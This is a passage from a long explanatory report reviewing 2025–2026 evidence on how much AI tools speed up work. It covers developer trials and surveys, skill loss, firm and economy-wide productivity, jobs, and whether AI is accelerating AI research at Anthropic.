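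Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the developers worked 0.84 times as fast as they did without it. Before the trial, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists outside the study predicted a 39% saving, and outside machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers could generally judge time fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

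Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the models lacked information about the projects' unwritten conventions. Finally, the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and correcting AI output. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code could still have gained a lot from the same tools.

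### A second trial without the keenest users

METR began another trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, making them 1.22 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

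METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did not complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

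Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

A reanalysis of the data supports the concern about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks developers held back were presumably of this kind, so including them would have raised the average. Nobody timed those tasks, so the size of the increase is unknown.

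### Speed and value

Surveys cost less than trials and do not require anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers estimated their own gains. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

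These answers can both be right, because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them faster. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 of them as before, and in the other ten she uses AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken her 90 hours by hand. Without AI, her week's output would have taken 120 hours, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 90 hours building them by hand. If they are worth as much to her project as 20 hours of her usual work, her week is now worth 50 hours of that work instead of 40, or 1.25 times as much. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value.

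Even the value figures may be too high. The respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

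The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to fill in a long survey about it.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

If people refuse to work without AI, researchers can still compare how they work with different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

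In this design, METR sets the task, so people cannot hold tasks back. But the result comes from a single task that suits AI well, because a program can measure how fast a script runs, so an agent can try many changes and keep those that work. The pilot also gives no figure for working without AI, and multiplying its 1.8 by the 1.22 from the earlier trial would not produce one, because the people and the work were different.

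A study of developers' everyday work found almost no difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. It measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

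The share had little room to rise because it was already about 93% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who submitted them had themselves accepted 95% of those that went through, usually without anyone else's approval. The measure therefore mostly records whether developers decided to keep their own code.

Hua's count of accepted changes per week is more informative. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched to the new model completed 2.4% more changes per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This makes a large increase in the number of changes unlikely, at least in the first week. The changes could still have become bigger or better, or the developers could have finished work earlier.

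The pilot and the GitHub study are therefore compatible. Opus 4.6, the older model in the pilot, is also weaker than Opus 4.8, which Hua's developers fell back on. But the largest difference is probably that METR measured progress towards a fixed goal, while developers on GitHub could use a better model to attempt harder tasks.

### Why the results differ

The table shows the main results converted to speed, where 1 means no change, with 95% confidence intervals. For Cui and colleagues, the conversion assumes that developers with and without the tool worked the same hours.

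| Study | People and work | Compared with | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Developers, one simple program | no AI | 2.26 |
| Noy and Zhang | Professionals, writing tasks | no AI | 1.67 |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers at three companies | no AI tool | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.46) |
| Ni and colleagues | New customer service agents | no AI assistant | 1.01 |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Experts on their own projects | no AI | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
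| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Experts on their own projects | no AI | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Experienced developers, more varied projects | no AI | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| METR, early 2026 survey | Technical workers, by their own estimate | no AI | 3 |
| METR, November 2026 pilot | One research task | an older model | 1.8 |

The largest measured gains over working without AI come from short tasks set by researchers. These tasks require no knowledge of a project's history, and the model can do most of the work. In real jobs, the model helps with some steps, but the others take as long as before, as happened at Alibaba.

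Experience also affects how much people gain, although novices do not always gain most. They did in customer support and in the trials at Microsoft and the other companies. In METR's first trial, the slowdown was greater on the tasks that developers knew best. But all these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, which mainly offered advice that an expert might not need. An agent that can carry out a long task may suit experts better, because they can specify the work precisely and notice mistakes, but none of these trials tested this.

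Better models probably explain part of the change between METR's two trials, since ten developers who took part in both went from working slower with AI to apparently working faster in less than a year. By the second trial, they also had more practice with AI, and they chose which tasks to submit. But model quality can't explain everything, because the developers in METR's first trial had better models than Peng and colleagues' volunteers and still got slower.

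The survey produced the largest number in the table but is the weakest evidence. METR's first trial both asked and timed the same people, and their estimates were almost 40 percentage points too optimistic. The second trial has the opposite bias, because it lost the people and tasks with the most to gain. In early 2026, experienced developers therefore probably did their existing work faster by an amount somewhere in the wide range between the second trial's small speedups and the survey's threefold gain. The models have improved since then.

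### Working without the model afterwards

AI help that speeds up people's work today could leave them less able to do it alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

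People who had been given the AI solved 57% of these last problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%. But the comparison was not entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and with AI even people who could not do fractions solved that many.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap narrowed, with scores of 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment used reading comprehension instead of fractions. Participants who had been given AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the other participants, and skipped more questions.

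| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. However, people chose how to use the AI, and the few who had it but ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group, which suggests that they were more able or motivated to begin with.

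The experiments provide good evidence of a short-term effect, but they do not show that AI damages existing skills. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of the others had mostly copied answers, so a lack of practice could explain much of the difference. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

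Other experiments had similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. A product that gives hints could therefore avoid some of the harm, although users in a hurry may prefer one that gives answers.

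Effects over years are much harder to measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can test what people have learned, but only on a small scale. AI companies' records cover vast numbers of users but show only what they do with AI's help. The same overview finds no proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Competitive programming is a partial exception, because programmers leave years of practice records online and some also enter contests that ban AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had qualified for leading international contests, probably because anyone who had let AI replace practice would have struggled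 to qualify.

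## Do the gains reach firms, pay and the wider economy?

When a foundation model speeds up only some of a worker's tasks, the whole job speeds up by less. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a gain on single tasks that shows up in finished output, pay or profit.

### How slow steps limit the whole job

Suppose a share *s* of the time a job takes becomes *k* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *s* of the old time, and the faster part takes *s*/*k*. The whole job is then this many times as fast:

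1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a model triples the speed of 30% of a job, the job takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the original time, so the worker is 1.25 times as fast. Even if the model did that 30% instantly, the worker would be only 1.43 times as fast. At Alibaba, identifying the customer's problem took about 36 seconds of a chat lasting nearly eight minutes, so identifying it instantly would have made agents about 1.08 times as fast.

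The formula assumes that workers can spend the time they save on the slow steps, but other people often do those steps. If developers write code faster while the same few senior engineers approve every change, the extra code waits for approval, and the firm finishes no more software than before. Reviewing may also take longer, because there is more code to read or more mistakes to find. In such cases the formula overstates the gain.

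### More code, but not much more software

Software firms are a good place to test this because they record every step from the first line of code to the finished product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used such records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study could compare those that already had a tool with those that did not yet have one.

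After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the firms completed only slightly more tasks and whole features, and the increase was not statistically significant. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, so completed work grew at most about 40% as much as lines of code did. The tasks had not become bigger either, judging by a machine learning estimate of how long each would take an engineer.

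Code review seems to have been the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

This does not necessarily mean that agents write bad code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents in open-source projects and finds that, in popular projects, their changes contained signs of security problems no more often than people's changes did. The agents differed a lot, though. The odds that a project later undid a change were 0.50 times the baseline odds for the best agent and 1.31 times the same baseline for the worst. Changes written by Claude Code were about eight times the typical size and waited longer for a first review, so the amount of code may explain part of the delay.

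Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger increases in coding and the same shrinkage afterwards. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who began using up to three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

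| What the developers produced | Times as much as without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

To explain this, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one can replace the other only to a small extent. If both inputs have equal weight, for example, the output *Y* of a stage is

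*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the incoming code and *H* is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

Since mid-2025, developers have added more new apps to several large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they studied, and a growing share of new apps reached hardly anyone. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

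Chen and Stratton found a 30% increase in lines of code, while the GitHub study found a seventeenfold increase. Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that had adopted a tool, including people who rarely used it. The GitHub study followed individuals who had chosen to start using one, often on their own public projects, where nobody else needs to approve a change. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, because an agent can write thousands of lines that nobody needs. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, yet this increased developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

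The GitHub study could not cover software that companies write for their own use, but Chen and Stratton used records from inside firms and found similarly weak pass-through. It is less certain that pass-through is as weak in other fields, because few of them keep such careful records of intermediate steps.

### Workers' time and pay

In most other jobs, the evidence on time saved comes from surveys. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports results from a regular European Central Bank (ECB) survey of people across the euro area. In 2026, 52% of workers said they had used AI for work, twice the share in 2024. The median user estimated that AI saved them three hours a week, or about 7.7% of working time.

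In June, 56% of AI users told the ECB that AI helped them do more work, and 47% said it improved the quality. Those who did no more work most often blamed the time they spent reviewing its output, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). So reviewing AI output, the main obstacle in Chen and Stratton's software firms, is also an obstacle in ordinary office work. However, these are workers' own impressions, and the developers in METR's first trial thought they were faster when they were slower.

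Payroll records avoid this problem. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

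Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' earnings or hours. The estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains.

Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks in the same job. Their employers may have benefited, but output per worker is hard to observe in an office, and getting through more email doesn't clearly justify a raise. AI also created new work for some users, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and offered training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

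Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, though they were too few to noticeably change the average. Changing occupation can raise pay whether or not someone uses a chatbot, so this does not show that AI caused the faster growth.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that pay rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little effect on unemployment. The Danish comparison is more direct because it separates AI users from non-users in the same occupations. But it ends in December 2024, before most workers had access to agents, so it cannot show how agents have affected pay.

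### What firms report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. Yet 89% of the executives said it had not affected productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

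They expected more from the next three years, predicting on average 1.4% higher productivity, 0.8% higher output and 0.7% fewer employees. Those changes in output and employment would raise output per employee by about 1.5%, close to the predicted 1.4%, so almost half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

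Other studies of firms give mixed results. One described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found no significant difference in productivity between AI users and non-users overall, although users in technology sectors were more likely to report higher productivity. Neuronfeed reports that a European Investment Bank study of over 12,000 firms found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% without job losses. An executive could easily miss a 4% gain in a year when sales and prices also changed, so the bank's finding may not contradict the executives' answers.

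For Britain, The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, an October 2026 review of international studies and expert interviews, describes gains that shrink at each step from task to job, team, organisation and economy. Only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI, and only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from it. The technology company that commissioned the research may gain from the report's advice to invest more, but the pattern is consistent with the independent studies.

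### An estimate for the whole economy

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It uses a principle similar to the bottleneck formula. If tasks that account for a small share of output become cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly that share times the cost saving.

productivity gain ≈ affected share of output × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the gain over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. With the same numbers (*s* = 0.046 and a 14.4% lower cost for the affected part), the bottleneck formula gives almost the same result.

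Each input comes from multiplying two figures. Acemoglu took about 20% of the economy's tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments, including the one on writing tasks, suggested labour cost savings of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in their total cost is 14.4%.

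Newer evidence suggests that the estimate of the affected share is too low. The 23% figure came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one task. A general model spreads its development cost over many uses, and more than half of euro-area workers already use AI in some form. Agents can also carry out longer tasks than the chatbots in the early experiments.

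If 52% of workers save 7.7% of their time, as the ECB's survey suggests, the total saving is about 4% of working hours. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the overall gain is about 2%, roughly three times what Acemoglu expects in a decade. But this assumes that workers use every saved hour productively, which Chen and Stratton's results give reason to doubt. It also assumes that workers estimate their savings accurately, and METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that.

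The Productivity Institute gives a much higher estimate, that Britain could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth by making better use of AI, or about 5% to 7% over ten years. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4%, a 5% gain would require AI to affect about 35% of output instead of 4.6%. If the saving were twice as large, AI would need to affect about 17%. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Acemoglu's measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, and the British one assumes that firms reorganise successfully. Still, they differ mostly over how much work AI will affect within a decade and how much it will cut the cost of that work. Neither fully captures new products or the possibility that AI will speed up research.

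### Investment and productivity in the American statistics

AI can raise a country's GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centres counts towards GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to separate the effect of this investment from that of higher productivity. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of that extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American GDP, so it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

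The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Furman calculates that the boom and the rise in share prices together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These figures reflect only extra demand and leave out any gain in productivity. Furman believes that productivity gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

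The most promising signs come from a few industries. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), output per worker in information, professional services and finance has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from 2.2% a year from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%. Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also find faster productivity growth in industries where more people use AI.

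These industries differ from others in many ways besides AI. In the information sector, output rose 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while the number of jobs fell 10%. Output per job therefore rose 50%, and about a quarter of that increase came from the loss of jobs. Many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The change came in 2022, as interest rates rose and well before today's agents existed. Britain, Canada and continental Europe have seen almost nothing like it. If AI were the main cause, countries using the same models should show at least some of the same effect, though Americans use them more.

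It is also uncertain whether American productivity has improved much once other causes are removed. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but it can grow because people have more equipment or because firms work their staff and machines harder. A measure that adjusts for both grew by only 0.07%, as the think tank CSIS points out in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. One year of such data is noisy, so this figure is weak evidence that AI has had no effect, but it is a good reason not to credit AI with the whole 2.5%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and find that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread.

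### Jobs

Higher productivity reduces employment only if output grows more slowly than output per worker. Cheaper software could lead customers to buy so much more of it that firms need more developers, or firms could produce the same amount of software with fewer developers. Overall employment has changed little so far. Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment at firms that adopted coding agents, but for engineers alone they can rule out only falls of more than 13.8%.

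The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the bank's estimate of 319,000 additional jobs building data centres. These jobs do not make up for the layoffs for the people who lost work, since few laid-off graphic designers become electricians, and the construction jobs may disappear when the building stops.

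Another firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counted 120,136 planned job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first nine months of 2026. Such counts also depend on what companies choose to announce, and a company may find it more flattering to cite AI than falling sales. But layoff counts leave out the people whom companies would have hired without AI.

Those people are often young. Stanford researchers reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Entry-level work often consists of the short, well-defined tasks that models do best, so one would expect AI to replace entry-level workers first.

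Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline among young workers in exposed Danish jobs too, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This suggests that something other than chatbots caused the decline, at least until the end of 2024. The comparison could miss effects that spread beyond adopting firms, for example if their cheaper services take customers from competitors, who then also hire fewer beginners. It also doesn't cover the past two years, when models improved a great deal. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, which seems fair given the evidence.

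Larger losses could come suddenly. Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies tended to delay layoffs from automation until recessions. If that happens again, steady employment figures in a growing economy are not a reliable guide to how AI will affect jobs.

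### Why the gains may grow

The bottleneck formula explains why little of the gain reaches firms, pay and the wider economy today, and how that could improve quickly. The table shows how many times as fast a whole job becomes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
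| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI helps with only 30% of a job, speeding up that part further soon adds little. Extending the same threefold speedup to 60% of the job saves more time than making the first 30% instant. In software, a model that reviews code reliably could therefore add more to output than one that writes it even faster. Automated reviews already outnumber human ones for some coding agents, and the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports.

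Better models will not remove every obstacle. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that some banks are holding back because they could be liable if an agent buys something a customer did not want. A more capable model may make fewer such mistakes, but somebody still has to decide who pays for them. Firms also have to change who does what, which can be slow, as it was for factories that took decades to benefit fully from electricity.

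Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that technologies with many uses usually become better and cheaper first, then firms adopt them, and only afterwards do productivity and employment change measurably. Firms may look less productive at first, because they pay for training and reorganisation before these produce anything. Economists call this dip and the later rise the productivity J-curve. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that one Stanford expert argued in February 2026 that the United States had already reached the rising part of the curve.

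The J-curve is hard to test early, because a technology that will pay off later can produce the same disappointing figures for years as one that never will. A better test is whether firms that adopted AI early and reorganised around it pull ahead of similar firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference in pay or employment by the end of 2024. Chen and Stratton's data run to March 2026, but many of their firms had used agents only briefly by then, and agents have improved since.

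## Are the models speeding up the making of better models?

AI companies also use their own models to develop new ones. When this makes their researchers faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models may speed up the researchers again. People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, especially once models run it with little human help.

This also makes the productivity gain a possible hazard. Companies need time to test a model for dangerous abilities and fix what they find, and governments need longer to write rules. If progress became twice as fast, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after four years' worth of progress at the old rate. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a far larger speedup, with many years of progress at the current rate happening within months. The pace could also rise substantially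 before AI can do all of the research. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for leaving this possibility out of its February risk report.

### When the loop grows and when it fades

Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop its next generation of models. Each new generation makes research *f* times as fast. But the easy ideas run out, so each generation also takes *d* times as much research as the one before. Generation *n* then takes this long:

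months = 12 × (*d*/*f*)^(*n* − 1)

| Generation | Months if *f* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.2 | Months if *f* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 24.9 |

The models help equally in both columns. When *d* is 1.2, the help outweighs the growing difficulty and the loop speeds up. The formula then fits infinitely many generations into five years, which is impossible, so some shortage would have to slow the loop first. When *d* is 1.8, each generation takes longer than the last, but AI still shortens the second one from 21.6 months to 14.4.

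Computing power is the most obvious constraint. Real companies add staff and chips every year, which the example leaves out, but working faster doesn't get researchers more chips. They also have to wait for experiments to run. Olmo 3's pretraining would still have taken 47 days if its team had written the code faster. Poor research judgment makes both problems worse, because a badly chosen experiment uses chips and time but produces little useful information.

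According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering made overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineering is only part of the research work, experiments need computing power as well as labour, and some progress comes from training on more data with more computation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether models have started speeding up the making of better models comes from Anthropic. METR had access to the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

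Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's benchmark index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The result depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once in spring 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace.

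*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Lewis's point that no such scale has equal units applies here too, so "twice as fast" depends partly on the index used.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. One such factor may be the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI found had apparently caused an earlier acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. If people invent a better training method without much help from AI, the index will still rise faster.

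Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that conclusion either.

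Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, the company's public risk report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is largely a matter of judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was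 low.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from METR's public findings. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training computation, and AI mainly speeds up the methods. Let *a* be the share of normal progress that comes from methods, and *A* the factor by which AI speeds up progress as a whole. Methods then have to improve *m* times as fast as before, where

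*m* = 1 + (*A* − 1)/*a*

Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to work *m*² times as fast for methods to improve *m* times as fast. The table assumes that methods account for between half and two-thirds of normal progress, which reproduces Cotra's figures of 2.5 to 3 for *m* when the overall pace doubles.

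| Overall progress, times as fast because of AI | Methods, times as fast | Researchers, times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates a factor of perhaps 10, with a lot of uncertainty. This would mean that every researcher does everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast, which would help a company far more than giving each of them nine assistants.

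Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits. But METR's first trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be, and METR considered Anthropic's February staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely for an earlier model.

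The first row of the table shows how much the result depends on METR's choice of method. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, then AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. Researchers would need to be only two or three times as fast to produce that speedup, which many people would find easier to believe.

### What Anthropic's own figures count

In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, meaning code accepted into its products and research tools. By September the share had passed 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). These figures measure who wrote the code. Engineers still decide what to build and review the result. The share would stay at 90% even if engineers asked for ten times as much code as they needed.

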